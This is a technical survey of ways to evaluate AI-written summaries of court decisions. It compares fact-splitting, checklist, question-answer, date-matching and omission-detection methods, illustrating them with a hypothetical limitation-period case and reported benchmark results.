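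The automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores when the researchers picked the best checker for each system. Averages can be this close even when many individual judgments are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Labelling every fact by coin toss would give an average of 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score. Readers who want to know whether a particular summary has a particular date right need the individual judgments, and Min and colleagues caution that the checker is imperfect on those.

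Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score, and court decisions strain all of them:

- *Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.* This is usually true of a filing date. It is less true of a court's reasons.
- *Every fact matters equally.* In a summary with 40 atomic facts, a wrong filing date costs 2.5 percentage points, and so does the wrong colour of Harlow's car.
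- *The source doesn't contradict itself.* An opinion that reports both sides' arguments does so on nearly every page.

The score also measures only precision. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A summary of Harlow's case that stops at the dismissal could score 100% despite having the same defect.

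Splitting causes another problem when the summary gives reasons. Suppose a summary states that the appeal court reversed because Harlow sued within two years. Its atomic facts are "the appeal court reversed" and "Harlow sued within two years". Both are true, so the sentence gets full marks. But the court reversed because Freight knew of the suit and naming Holdings was a mistake about identity. The error was in the word "because", which is in neither fact. (*ARC* splits courts' arguments into small facts all the same.)

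### Longer legal points

Tan and colleagues, who work at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, designed their pointwise method to avoid this problem. They observe that single-clause units work well enough for news. For example, a sentence saying that a football team got no penalty for a clash in the 51st minute splits neatly into three facts. Legal sentences often can't be split so neatly. One half can present a lower court's rejected view as fact, as with the listings aimed at UK consumers. The other half can be nearly useless because it leaves out the issue in dispute. "The appeal court disagreed with the trial court" is true of Harlow's case, but it doesn't specify what they disagreed about, and two courts can disagree on one issue while agreeing on another.

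Tan and colleagues therefore use longer units, which they call points, and follow four rules when splitting a sentence:

- If the sentence specifies who said something, or which law provides it, every resulting point must include that.
- Each factor in a list becomes its own point. A sentence giving three grounds for a finding of serious harm becomes three points, and each begins with the court's agreement.
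- A sentence with a "because" or "therefore" can become two points. In their example the second point still refers back to the first, so the link survives.
- A conditional sentence stays whole if splitting would change its meaning, however long it is.

The researchers tested the method on seven UK Supreme Court cases, using the Court's press summaries as references. For each case they generated five summaries with different prompts and models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Amazon's Titan Text). They manually split all the summaries into points and matched the points. They took examples for the automatic methods from three cases and tested the methods on the other four, which had 20 generated summaries.

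To compare automatic splitting with their own, the researchers took each hand-made point and found its highest ROUGE-1 score against any machine-made point. Recall is the average of these scores. Precision is calculated the same way, but starts from each machine-made point and finds its highest score against any hand-made point.

| Method of splitting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 0.70 | 0.81 |
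| A2CU, an earlier program that uses single clauses | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Dense X, a model that extracts longer statements | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Dense X, fine-tuned on the legal points | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 25 examples | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The last two rows have similar scores, but their points were not equally good. One sentence listed factors that a court would weigh, including whether an applicant had failed to use a right under foreign law. The fine-tuned model stated as fact that the applicant had failed to use it, while Claude kept the "whether". The fine-tuned model's version differs from Claude's only in dropping five of the 23 words, so its ROUGE-1 score against Claude's is 0.88. ROUGE is a reasonable way to check splitting, which mostly preserves the original words, but the score barely drops for the kind of mistake that the longer points are meant to prevent.

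Claude 3.5 Sonnet then decides whether a point in the reference summary and a point in the generated summary are the same. Its prompt includes the whole reference summary, the points before and after each of the two points, and worked examples from other cases. Two points match if they give the same step of reasoning, the same part of a legal test, the same conclusion by the same court, or the same background facts. They don't match if different courts or parties are making the argument, or if one gives a conclusion and the other gives the reasons for it.

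These instructions have no rule for two sentences that describe the same event with different dates. A model might reasonably classify "Harlow sued on 14 January 2021" and "Harlow sued on 14 March 2021" as either the same background information or different information. Anyone using the method to check dates should add a rule for such cases.

To save computation, Claude receives only the five generated points whose vectors are closest to that of each reference point. A later step assigns each generated point to at most one reference point.

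Claude's matches, judged pair by pair, had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.31 for cosine similarity alone. Their precision was about 0.60, so roughly four in ten were wrong. Using several hundred worked examples gave no better results than using about ten. Many of the false matches paired one generated point with several reference points, an error that the assignment step corrects. After that step, the F1 for whether the summary covered each reference point was 0.85, compared with 0.66 for cosine similarity.

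The higher figure counts a match regardless of which generated point was matched. If the method pairs the reference's account of the reversal with a sentence about the dismissal, the result still counts as correct as long as the summary mentions the reversal elsewhere. This is fine for a total, but it makes the list of matches less reliable for someone trying to find out what a summary got wrong.

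**Scoring.** The score is recall, meaning the weighted share of reference points that the summary covers. The weights stop a long list from dominating. Each word in a point gets a weight:

- weight of a word = times it appears in the original paragraph ÷ times it appears in all the points from that paragraph, up to a maximum of 1
- weight of a point = sum of its words' weights ÷ sum for all points in the summary

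The method first reduces words to their dictionary forms. For example, the sentence "The court cited Freight's knowledge and Harlow's mistake" becomes two points, "The court cited Freight's knowledge" and "The court cited Harlow's mistake". The words "the", "court" and "cited" appear once in the original and twice in the points, so each counts for half. Each point therefore totals 3.5, and the two together total 7 instead of 10. In the scores made by hand, a partial match gets half credit.

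The fully automatic scores were close to the hand-made ones:

| Method | Correlation within a case | Correlation over all summaries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.350 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.134 |
| BERTScore | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.325 |
| A2CU | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.093 |
| Pointwise, about ten matching examples | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.037 |
| Pointwise, several hundred examples | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.035 |

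The typical error is the root mean squared difference from the hand-made score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using single clauses, A2CU ranks summaries of the same case fairly well, but its scores, unlike the pointwise scores, can't be compared between cases. The improvement across all summaries is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the within-case figures can't be, because there are only five summaries per case.

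These correlations are very high, but there is reason to discount them somewhat, because the human scores come from the same procedure, with people splitting and matching points by the same rules. The result shows that a model can do the procedure nearly as its designers do, which is valuable because doing it by hand is slow. It doesn't show that lawyers would prefer the summaries with higher scores. The experiment also covers only recall, so a summary could include every reference point plus a dozen false ones and still score well.

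### Checklist items

With atomic facts and points, the items to check depend on the text. A checklist sets those items in advance, which makes sense for lawsuits because readers want to know much the same things about each one.

For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with legal researchers to write a 26-item checklist for summaries of case records. The experts spent more than ten hours on it. Earlier checklists for grading AI output were often written by a language model or used criteria such as whether a response was "useful". The 26 items, which are the same for every case, instead name specific content, such as the cause of action (the legal ground for the suit), the statute or constitutional provision behind it, and the remedy sought.

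The benchmark has 100 cases for this summarization task. The researchers chose them partly for difficulty, which they judged by the length of the documents and the number of appeals, complaints and dockets. The documents average about 114,000 tokens per case, and the human-written summaries average about 1,800.

The steps are as follows:

1. Extraction: GPT-4o goes through the reference summary and pulls out everything relevant to each item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing. A cheaper open model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same for the generated summary.
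2. Matching: for each item, GPT-4o decides whether the reference contains everything the generated summary has, and whether the generated summary contains everything the reference has.
3. Scoring: precision is the share of items on which the reference contains the summary's information. Recall is the share on which the summary contains the reference's information. The researchers compute F1 for each summary and average it over the cases.

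Each item passes or fails as a whole. Suppose one item covers the court's rulings, and the reference for Harlow's case lists the dismissal and the reversal. A summary with only the reversal passes on precision but fails on recall. A summary with both, plus a true ruling on a minor motion that the reference left out, passes on recall but fails on precision. This is the same problem with checking only against the reference, but it is more severe here because one extra ruling makes the whole item fail. Dou and colleagues make the check less strict by listing each value separately, with the exact words that support it.

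The scores were very low. The best of 11 models on the legal summaries was GPT-4o-mini, with an F1 of 16.5 out of 100. GPT-4o got 13.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.5, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 2.8. Newer models did better but not well: Papernotes' *ExpertLongBench*, an online digest of the version published in 2026, lists 27.2 for GPT-5, 25.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3 for o3. (The headline figure in *ExpertLongBench* itself, 33.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is an average over 11 tasks that include chemistry and clinical notes.)

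All-or-nothing scoring and true details missing from the reference must account for some of the gap between 16.5 and a perfect score, so the score doesn't mean that five-sixths of a summary is false. But models also filled in items wrongly. Across all 11 tasks, their outputs addressed more than 67% of the checklist items, far more than they got right. Ruan and colleagues worry that readers will trust such an output because it looks complete. For the same reason, counting how many items a summary addresses is a poor test.

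It is less clear how far to trust the grading. People and models checked the reference checklists for the legal summaries and for clinical notes, and found them more than 90% faithful and complete. On the legal summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on the matching with a kappa of 0.81. That is high, but two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a lawyer would agree with them. When other models were tried as judges, their agreement with GPT-4o was lowest on the benchmark's two legal tasks.

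### Question-answer pairs

Another way to test a summary is to see which questions it can answer. Xu and Ashley (2023), in *A Question-Answering Approach to Evaluating Legal Summaries*, built such a test around the three argument roles, using GPT-4 throughout:

1. Extraction: GPT-4 reads the reference summary, in which annotators have marked the issue, reasons and conclusion, and writes questions with answers. For a case about a search warrant, it asked what the warrant was for, what test the judge applied, and what the conclusion was.
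2. Matching: GPT-4 answers the same questions from the generated summary alone.
3. Scoring: GPT-4 compares each answer with the reference's answer and gives it a grade from 0 (can't find the answer) to 10 (very close).

The validation was small, covering ten Canadian cases with three generated summaries each, from BART, LED (a model built for long documents) and GPT-4. The ten reference summaries yielded 48 question-answer pairs. One human evaluator found that all 48 answers were correct and that 42 of the questions captured the information they should. The evaluator then judged, yes or no, whether each answer from a generated summary was right. To compare GPT-4's grades with these judgments, Xu and Ashley counted grades of 5 or more as "yes". The table gives the correlations between GPT-4's ratings and the evaluator's.

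| Type of question | BART summaries | LED summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Reason | −0.07 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Conclusion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| All questions | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 was moderately good at grading answers about issues. On reasons, its grades had essentially no relation to the evaluator's for two of the three models. Xu and Ashley conclude that the method tends to align with human judgment on issues and reasons, but their numbers for reasons don't support this. The 0.87 for LED also calls for caution because it is higher than the correlation for any single type of question. That is possible only if some of it comes from differences between the types, for instance if both graders marked answers about one type lower. Splitting at most 48 answers per model into three types also leaves too few in each for a stable correlation.

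The evaluator also noticed that some answers went well beyond the generated summary and that others contained invented content. When an answer is legally correct but isn't in the summary, the summary gets credit for GPT-4's knowledge. Questions can also leak information to the model. For example, "Why did the appeal court reverse?" reveals that the court reversed, even if the summary stops at the dismissal. A safer question is "What did the appeal court decide?", with an instruction to answer "not stated" when the summary doesn't give the decision.

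Since the questions come only from the reference, the method misses errors they don't cover. Summary B's impossible dismissal date would not lower its score, because no question would be about it. Min and colleagues also tried checking facts by generating a question and comparing answers, but this worked less well than asking whether the fact was true. They attribute the difference to a lack of control over the content of the questions.

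### Matching the unit to the task

Small units are best for details with one right answer, and larger ones for anything that depends on who said it or why. A full evaluation of one summary will probably need more than one kind of unit.

| What to check | Suitable unit | Standard | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Atomic facts, each with one date and its event | The source | One wrong number makes the whole unit false. In a longer point or a graded answer, it might pass as close enough. |
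| Events in a case record | Checklist items, with each event listed separately | A reference for what to include, the record for truth | The checker looks for the same kinds of event in every case, so a missing settlement or appeal leaves a visible gap. |
| Events in a single opinion | Date-event pairs | A reference for what to include, the opinion for truth | Many items on a checklist for whole lawsuits won't apply to one opinion. |
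| Issues and conclusions | Longer points, or questions with known answers | A reference for coverage, the opinion for truth | A point keeps the name of the court with its conclusion. Questions worked moderately well for issues. |
| Reasons | Longer points | A reference for coverage, the opinion for truth | Atomic facts can lose the speaker and the "because", and GPT-4's grades for answers about reasons were unreliable. |

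## Checking dates and the order of events

The simplest way to check the dates in a summary is to look each one up in the opinion. This catches invented dates but misses real dates attached to the wrong event. To catch both errors, an evaluator must match the events in the summary to those in the opinion before comparing their dates. The evaluator can then use arithmetic to check whether the dates are possible together.

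### Looking up numbers

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement Summarization?*, checked summaries of 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments using NumPrec, the share of the numbers in a summary that also appear in the judgment. These numbers include dates, section numbers, sums of money and prison terms. Of the eight model versions they tested, LegLED, whose legal training data came from US securities litigation, scored lowest at 0.82. LegPegasus-IN, which had extra training on Indian judgments, scored highest at 0.995. ChatGPT scored 0.95 or 0.96, depending on the prompt.

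These models are long out of date, but their mistakes still show what a lookup can and can't find. LegLED's summary of a 1961 case dates a New York court's judgment to 27 September 2019. Another model's summary of the same case contains the date 27 September 1960, so LegLED probably got only the year wrong. A lookup finds this error easily because a 1961 judgment can't contain a 2019 date.

In a different case, ChatGPT named four people as the appellants and reported that the court had sentenced them for contempt, but they were the appellants' lawyers. All four names appear in the judgment, so searching it for the names wouldn't reveal the mistake.

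Dates can go wrong in the same way. Here is a summary of Harlow's case with two wrong dates:

> A collision injured Harlow on 3 March 2019. Harlow sued on 14 June 2021. The two-year limit expired on 20 April 2021. The trial court dismissed the claim as late on 9 September 2022, but the appeal court reversed that decision on 6 June 2024, holding that the claim was in time.

If a program checks each number separately, this summary gets a perfect NumPrec score, because all ten numbers in its five dates are in the opinion. The 14 and the 2021 in the wrong date, "14 June 2021", match because Harlow sued on 14 January 2021. Looking up whole dates catches this error, since 14 June 2021 isn't in the opinion. But 20 April 2021 still passes, because it is in the opinion as the date of the amendment, which the summary doesn't mention.

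### Extracting and matching the pairs

A fuller check has six steps:

1. Extract every date-event pair from the summary and from the opinion, along with the words that support it.
2. Write all the dates in one format.
3. Turn relative dates, such as "two weeks later", into calendar dates.
4. Match each event in the summary to the same event in the opinion.
5. Compare the dates and label each pair.
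6. Compute whether the order and the deadlines are possible.

The entry for each extracted event should include who acted, in which court, and whether the court accepted that the event happened on that date, since parties often disagree about dates. In *Time as Structure*, a study of filing deadlines, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) found that one of their systems had taken a dismissal date from an argument that the claimant lost.

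Extraction also misses relevant dates. In a small pilot, a legal professional checked Zhyrko and colleagues' tool on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 entries the tool extracted were correct, but it missed six legally relevant dates, and its check for gaps flagged only two of them. The other four included dates with only a month and year, and a second event on a date that was already in the list.

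It therefore makes sense for a person to correct the list for the opinion once and reuse it for every summary of that case. Kalamkar, Venugopalan and Raghavan (2021), in *Benchmarks for Indian Legal NLP*, proposed a similar method for a benchmark of legal timelines, in which a model drafts the timeline and people add missing events and fix the order. They thought these people would need to read the language well but wouldn't have to be lawyers. That is probably true for collisions and filings, but less so for an event like the end of a continuing course of discrimination, whose date can itself be a legal question.

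The checker writes every date in one format, usually the international standard ISO 8601, in which 14 January 2021 becomes 2021-01-14. The checker has to know the court's country, because 3/4/2021 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. If a text gives only "January 2021", the entry should be 2021-01, without an invented day.

Incomplete dates such as "by 31 March" need a year from the context. When Zhyrko and colleagues ran a standard date-reading program with one fixed reference date for all documents, it placed an event from a 1984 document in 2020. They fixed this by using the earliest full date in each document as its reference. They also had to ignore years that stood alone, because many were part of citations.

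**Relative dates.** Suppose the opinion adds that Harlow appealed two weeks after the dismissal. The entry should record the starting event (the dismissal), the interval (two weeks) and the resulting date (23 September 2022). The starting event lets a checker catch a summary that gives the right interval but counts it from the wrong event. One summary in Heddaya and colleagues' study, for example, counted a suspect's detention from his statement instead of his arrest. Intervals given in months should not be converted to days, because three months from 10 June is 10 September, but 90 days from 10 June is 8 September.

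The hard part of working out a relative date is finding its starting event. Zhyrko and colleagues ran two extractors, one using fixed rules and one using a language model, on 41 contracts. Together they produced 19 links between dates that a program could use in calculations, and only four were right. The lengths of the intervals were almost always consistent, but most errors came from attaching an interval to an unrelated date. In all three of the language model's correct links, one sentence named both the interval and its starting event, as in "within one month after the entry into force of this Agreement". A person should probably check any relative date whose starting event is in a different sentence.

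Evaluators have to match events in the summary to events in the decision by what happened, because matching by date would make it impossible to find a wrong date. For example, "The court ruled against Harlow" matches only the trial court's dismissal. If a language model does the matching, hiding the dates from it should help keep it from pairing two different events just because they share a date.

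### Labelling the pairs

Each pair gets one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example from Harlow's case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same event, same date | "A collision injured Harlow on 3 March 2019" |
| Wrong date | The event is in the opinion, but the date isn't | "Harlow sued on 14 June 2021" |
| Right date, wrong event | The date is in the opinion, but it belongs to another event | "The limit expired on 20 April 2021" |
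| Less precise | The date is true but vaguer than in the opinion | "Harlow sued in January 2021" |
| Unsupported | The opinion has no such event | "Freight offered to settle on 2 May 2021" |
| Missing | The event is in the opinion but not in the summary | No mention of the amendment |

How precise a date must be depends on what the reader needs it for. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, has a similar rule. An answer with a wrong date scores zero if the question calls for one date, but for questions about relative times, the required precision can be a year, a month or a full date. "January 2021" is precise enough for Harlow's suit because the limit expired after the end of January. "Early 2021" isn't, because it could mean before or after 3 March. For the reversal, "June 2024" would be precise enough.

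Here are the labels for the summary above:

| Event | Date in the opinion | Date in the summary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 3 March 2019 | 3 March 2019 | Correct |
| Original suit | 14 January 2021 | 14 June 2021 | Wrong date |
| Limit expires | 3 March 2021 | 20 April 2021 | Right date, wrong event |
| Amendment | 20 April 2021 | None | Missing |
| Dismissal | 9 September 2022 | 9 September 2022 | Correct |
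| Reversal | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2024 | Correct |

Matching only the dates gives a precision of 4/5, because four of the summary's five dates appear in the opinion, and a recall of 4/6. Matching pairs gives a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/6, so F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.55. The whole difference comes from 20 April 2021, which the first method counts as correct and the second counts as an error.

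(A real opinion may also contain dozens of minor dates, such as hearing dates, which shouldn't count towards recall.)

The labels are more useful than the scores, which give a harmless error the same weight as a decisive one. Someone correcting the summary also needs to know that 20 April is the date of the amendment, because this shows that the summary has merged two events.

### Computing the order and the deadline

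A program can test the dates for consistency with one subtraction:

days late = date of filing − (starting date + time limit)

A positive result means the claim was late. In the summary above, the starting date is 3 March 2019 and the limit is two years, so the last day to sue was 3 March 2021. Harlow sued on 14 June 2021, which is 103 days late. But according to the summary, the appeal court held that the claim was in time, which can't be right if the original suit was late, so at least one of the dates must be wrong.

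The same calculation shows the second error. Two years from the collision is 3 March 2021, but the summary gives the expiry date as 20 April, 48 days later. Even if 20 April were correct, a suit filed on 14 June would be 55 days late.

This check doesn't require the opinion, so it is an easy first test. It can't identify which date is wrong, because a wrong collision date could produce the same contradiction, so someone still has to consult the opinion.

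The program also needs the right counting rule. In Harlow's case, the limit expires on the second anniversary of the collision. UK statutes often give a period "beginning with" a date, so the first day counts and the period ends a day earlier. If the program applied that rule to Harlow, it would calculate 2 March 2021 and flag a correct summary as wrong.

The order of events can be checked in a similar way, because some events must come before others. A complaint comes before its amendment, and a ruling comes before the appeal against it. The opinion dates Harlow's amendment to 20 April 2021, which is 55 days before the summary's date for the original filing, so the two dates can't both be right.

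The program should order events by their dates and by words such as "after", not by their position in the text, because a good summary may well start with the final ruling. One possible score is the share of event pairs in the right order. The summary has five events, which make ten pairs, and nine are in the right order. The error is that the summary has the time limit expiring before Harlow sued. The score is still 0.90, even though the order of those two events is the central issue in the case, so a checker should list the reversed pairs rather than report only an average.

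Checking the arithmetic misses many date errors. If the summary gave 14 February 2021 as the date Harlow sued, the date would be wrong but still within the limit, and every calculation would work. The calculations would also work if all six dates were moved a year later. Consistency checks can catch errors that a hurried reader of the opinion might miss, but they can't replace comparing the summary with the opinion.

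### Letting a program do the arithmetic

An August 2026 study by Zhyrko and colleagues is a reason to be careful about asking a language model to check a summary's account of the deadline against the opinion, even though that would be easier. They compared models that answer deadline questions directly with a two-part system, in which a model or a rule-based extractor only finds the dates and a program calculates the deadline. If the system can't tell which event starts the period, it declines to answer and explains why.

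The cases came from the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, and the deadlines are harder than Harlow's. Suppose an employer dismisses someone on 10 March. A three-month limit beginning with that day ends on 9 June. If the employee contacts the conciliation service ACAS on 1 May and gets its certificate on 22 May, 21 days don't count, and the deadline moves to 30 June. (The employee also gets at least a month after the certificate, but here that month ends earlier.)

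The researchers used six judgments from 2025 and 2026 and evaluated one of them under two statutes, for a total of seven test cases. Before giving the judgments to the models, they removed every sentence that stated the deadline or whether the claim was late. The program used dates that people had verified.

| System | Correct on whether the claim was late | Exact deadlines | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
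| Program with verified dates | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small model | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |

The deadline columns have different totals because the researchers checked the program against the two deadlines that the judges had stated. The program failed once, on a judgment that left out the conciliation dates it needed.

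GPT-5.4 made its most worrying errors in two of its seven answers, where it correctly calculated that the claim was late but then answered that it was in time. The three GPT models contradicted their own calculations in six of 21 answers, each time saying that a late claim was in time. Anyone who asks a model grader whether a summary has the deadline right should therefore also ask for the dates and the calculation, and ignore the verdict if it contradicts them.

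A summary may also correctly report that a claim was late but get the dates wrong. The two-part system made this kind of error when the researchers ran it without human help. In 28 runs over the seven cases, it answered 14 times and was right about whether the claim was late in 12, but only nine of those 12 answers had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the system started the period 206 days too early and mistook a workplace grievance for the legal claim.

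Seven cases are too few to estimate error rates, so the researchers generated more. In each case, they moved the date that starts the period one day at a time, from 30 days on one side of the deadline to 30 days on the other. This produced 61 versions of each case, or 427 in total, about half of them late. The table compares the two methods, both using Gemma 4 E4B to read the judgments.

| | Model extracts, program calculates | Model answers directly |
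|---|---|---|
| 286 cases that both answered | 90.2% | 61.2% |
| All 427 cases, counting no answer as an error | 60.4% | 64.6% |

The two-part system loses its lead in the second row because it gave no answer in a third of the cases. Nearly all the difficulty is in reading the judgment. When the system had found the correct starting date, it was right 98.3% of the time. When it hadn't, it was right 53.8% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

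The first row is probably more relevant to someone checking summaries, because a checker can pass a case to a person when the system declines to answer. In a tool that has to produce a deadline, declining is a serious failure. The 90.2% is still a rough figure because the 427 cases are variations on seven, and a system that misreads one judgment tends to fail on all 61 versions of it. Averaging over the seven cases instead gives 87.1% against 66.1%. The same program also computed the correct answers, so the experiment couldn't reveal a mistake in its legal rules.

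Asking a model the same thing several ways is no substitute for checking dates and the order of events. Researchers asked GPT-5.4 six related questions about each of seven cases. When they asked the questions separately, its answers contradicted each other in four cases. When they asked all six together, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.

### What models find easy and hard about legal time

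*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) tests a wider range of skills on Chinese law. Its 3,800 questions are divided into nine tasks: three on the history of statutes, four on the timeline of a case, and two on whether a time limit has passed. The timeline questions come from real civil judgments, and people checked the dates. Legal experts reviewed the cases for the time-limit questions.

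The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1-8B, and two trained on legal data, LegalOne-8B and DISC-LawLLM-7B. The table gives scores out of 100 for the two best, which reasoned at length before answering, and for the weakest, which answered immediately.

| Task | Questions | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
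| When did this version of a statute take effect? | 485 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 6.6 |
| Which version was in force on this date? | 452 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 12.8 |
| Was this version in force on this date? | 480 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 53.5 |
| Did one event follow, meet or fall within another? | 450 | 88.2 | 92.8 | 28.0 |
| How many days passed between two events? | 550 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 23.5 |
| What is the order of these four events? | 500 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 44.8 |
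| Which events are nearest to, or between, these? | 594 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 35.4 |
| Has this legal right expired? | 180 | 74.4 | 69.4 | 40.0 |
| Has the time limit for suing passed? | 109 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 8.3 |
| Overall | 3,800 | 84.6 | 82.8 | 28.1 |

The two best models almost always put events in order and counted the days between them correctly. They were much worse at deciding whether a time limit had passed, which requires knowing the rule and choosing the event that starts the period. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with this. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for counting days from 71.8 to 98.6, but lowered its score for time limits on suing from 83.0 to 73.8. (With 109 questions, some of that drop may be chance.)

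The ordering task is easier than checking a real summary, because the model gets four events with full dates at least a day apart and chooses from a fixed set of answers. Li and colleagues left out events dated only by month, because an event dated February 2012 can't be placed before or after one dated 5 February 2012.

Neither *LexKairos* nor *Time as Structure* tests summaries. A summarizer mostly copies dates from the opinion, and a model that is bad at calculating deadlines may still copy dates correctly. A score of 74 for time limits therefore does not mean that a quarter of summaries have a wrong date.

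A checker can probably rely on a strong model to put events in order once the model has the right list. Zhyrko and colleagues' own system did worse than a model answering directly when the task was only to put two events in order. It is better to have a program calculate deadlines and a person confirm the starting event. The results suggest being most suspicious of sentences such as "Harlow sued seven weeks before the limit expired", where the summarizer may have worked out something that the opinion doesn't state. If a summary specifies which version of a statute applied, the checker should look that up, because the models often got the statute right and the version wrong.

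### How often summaries get dates wrong

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that counts date errors in 2026 models' summaries of court decisions. The nearest legal figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates in Dou and colleagues' tests on case records. A filing date is about the easiest date in a lawsuit to find, so the score for dates in general would probably be lower.

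One reason for the gap is that evaluators tend to include dates in a broader score. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, for example, legal experts gave each summary one grade for the consistency of its facts, information and decisions. A wrong year and an invented party both lower that grade, so nobody can tell from it how many dates were wrong.

In medical research, *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used a model grader to check 52 summaries of patients' mental health records and counted timing errors separately. The summaries placed 96.2% of events correctly in time. There were 257 timing errors, which implies roughly 6,700 events in total and about five errors per summary. At least half of the summaries had no timing errors, so the rest averaged about ten or more.

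These error rates are for summaries of medical records and may not carry over to court opinions. But all 52 summaries also received the top grade for general faithfulness to the record, with only five distorted claims among them, so a reader relying on that grade would have missed the 257 timing errors.

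## Checking that no important event is missing

Checking each statement in a summary against the opinion can catch a wrong date but not an omitted event. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, notes that the usual accuracy metrics have this limitation because they start from what the summary contains. To find an omission, the checker has to know beforehand which events the summary should include.

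Asking a language model whether anything important is missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and measured how often a model grader gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Across eight versions of the grader, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Random guessing would get 50%.

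The grader did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Because it still missed most omissions, a person should at least correct the list of facts.

### Drawing up the list

For a single opinion, an evaluator can make the list in three steps:

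1. Write down every event in the opinion: what happened between the parties, what they filed, and what each court ruled. Each action gets its own line and its date.
2. Cross out the events that no reader of a summary would need, such as extensions of time.
3. For each remaining event, imagine a summary without it. Could a reader still tell who won and what the dispute was about?

The third step identifies Harlow's amendment as an important event. If a summary omits it, readers can't tell why a court dismissed the claim as late, since Harlow sued in January 2021 and the time limit didn't expire until March. Li and colleagues warn that missing or misordered events can distort legal cause and effect.

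A reference summary is a good first draft of the list of important events, but it may have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Court syllabuses are probably reviewed more than clinicians' notes, but they leave things out on purpose.

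With thousands of cases, nobody can draw up every list by hand. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a program on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The program learns which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, then flags sentences it scores highly that a generated summary doesn't cover. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a model grader did, and each summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13 to check.

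Someone could train a legal version on syllabuses or on CanLII's human-written summaries. It would learn what writers usually include. Most amended complaints don't matter much, so it might well give a low score to the one that decides a case like Harlow's.

### Weights and required events

Here is another faulty summary of Harlow's case:

> Harlow sued on 14 January 2021. The two-year limit expired on 3 March 2021. The parties settled on 2 May 2022. The trial court dismissed the claim as late on 9 September 2022, but the appeal court reversed that decision on 6 June 2024.

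The summary includes four of the six events, omits the collision and the amendment, and adds a settlement that never happened. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73.

Suppose a second summary is the same except that it includes the amendment and leaves out the dismissal. Its F1 is also 0.73, but its readers can make sense of the case, unlike readers of the first summary. They can see what the parties were arguing about, and they can work out from the reversal that the trial court ruled the other way.

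The obvious remedy is to weight events by importance. In the table below, an event gets a weight of 3 if readers would misunderstand the outcome or the dispute without it, 2 if it helps them follow the steps, and 1 if it is background.

| Event | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | The reader can do without it if the summary gives the expiry date |
| Original suit | 3 | The amendment counts as filed on this date |
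| Limit expires | 3 | It makes the amendment late without the special rule |
| Amendment | 3 | The appeal is about whether it was in time |
| Dismissal | 2 | The reversal implies it |
| Reversal | 3 | It is the outcome |

Weighted recall is the total weight of the listed events in the summary divided by the total weight of the list, which is 15. The first summary scores 11/15, or 0.73, and the second scores 12/15, or 0.80. To calculate precision, we also assign the invented settlement a weight of 3, because a settlement would end the lawsuit. Weighted precision is 11/14 for the first summary and 12/15 for the second, and weighted F1 is 0.76 and 0.80.

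The weights rank the two summaries correctly, but only narrowly, and they raise the score of the incomprehensible one. Larger weights would widen the gap, but in any average, enough minor events can make up for a missing decisive one.

It is safer to mark a few events as required and fail any summary that lacks one of them. In Harlow's case, these would be the four events with a weight of 3. A second rule should fail any summary with an invented event that would change the outcome, because checking for required events doesn't detect additions. Both summaries fail the second rule. Without the settlement, the second summary would pass and the first would still fail.

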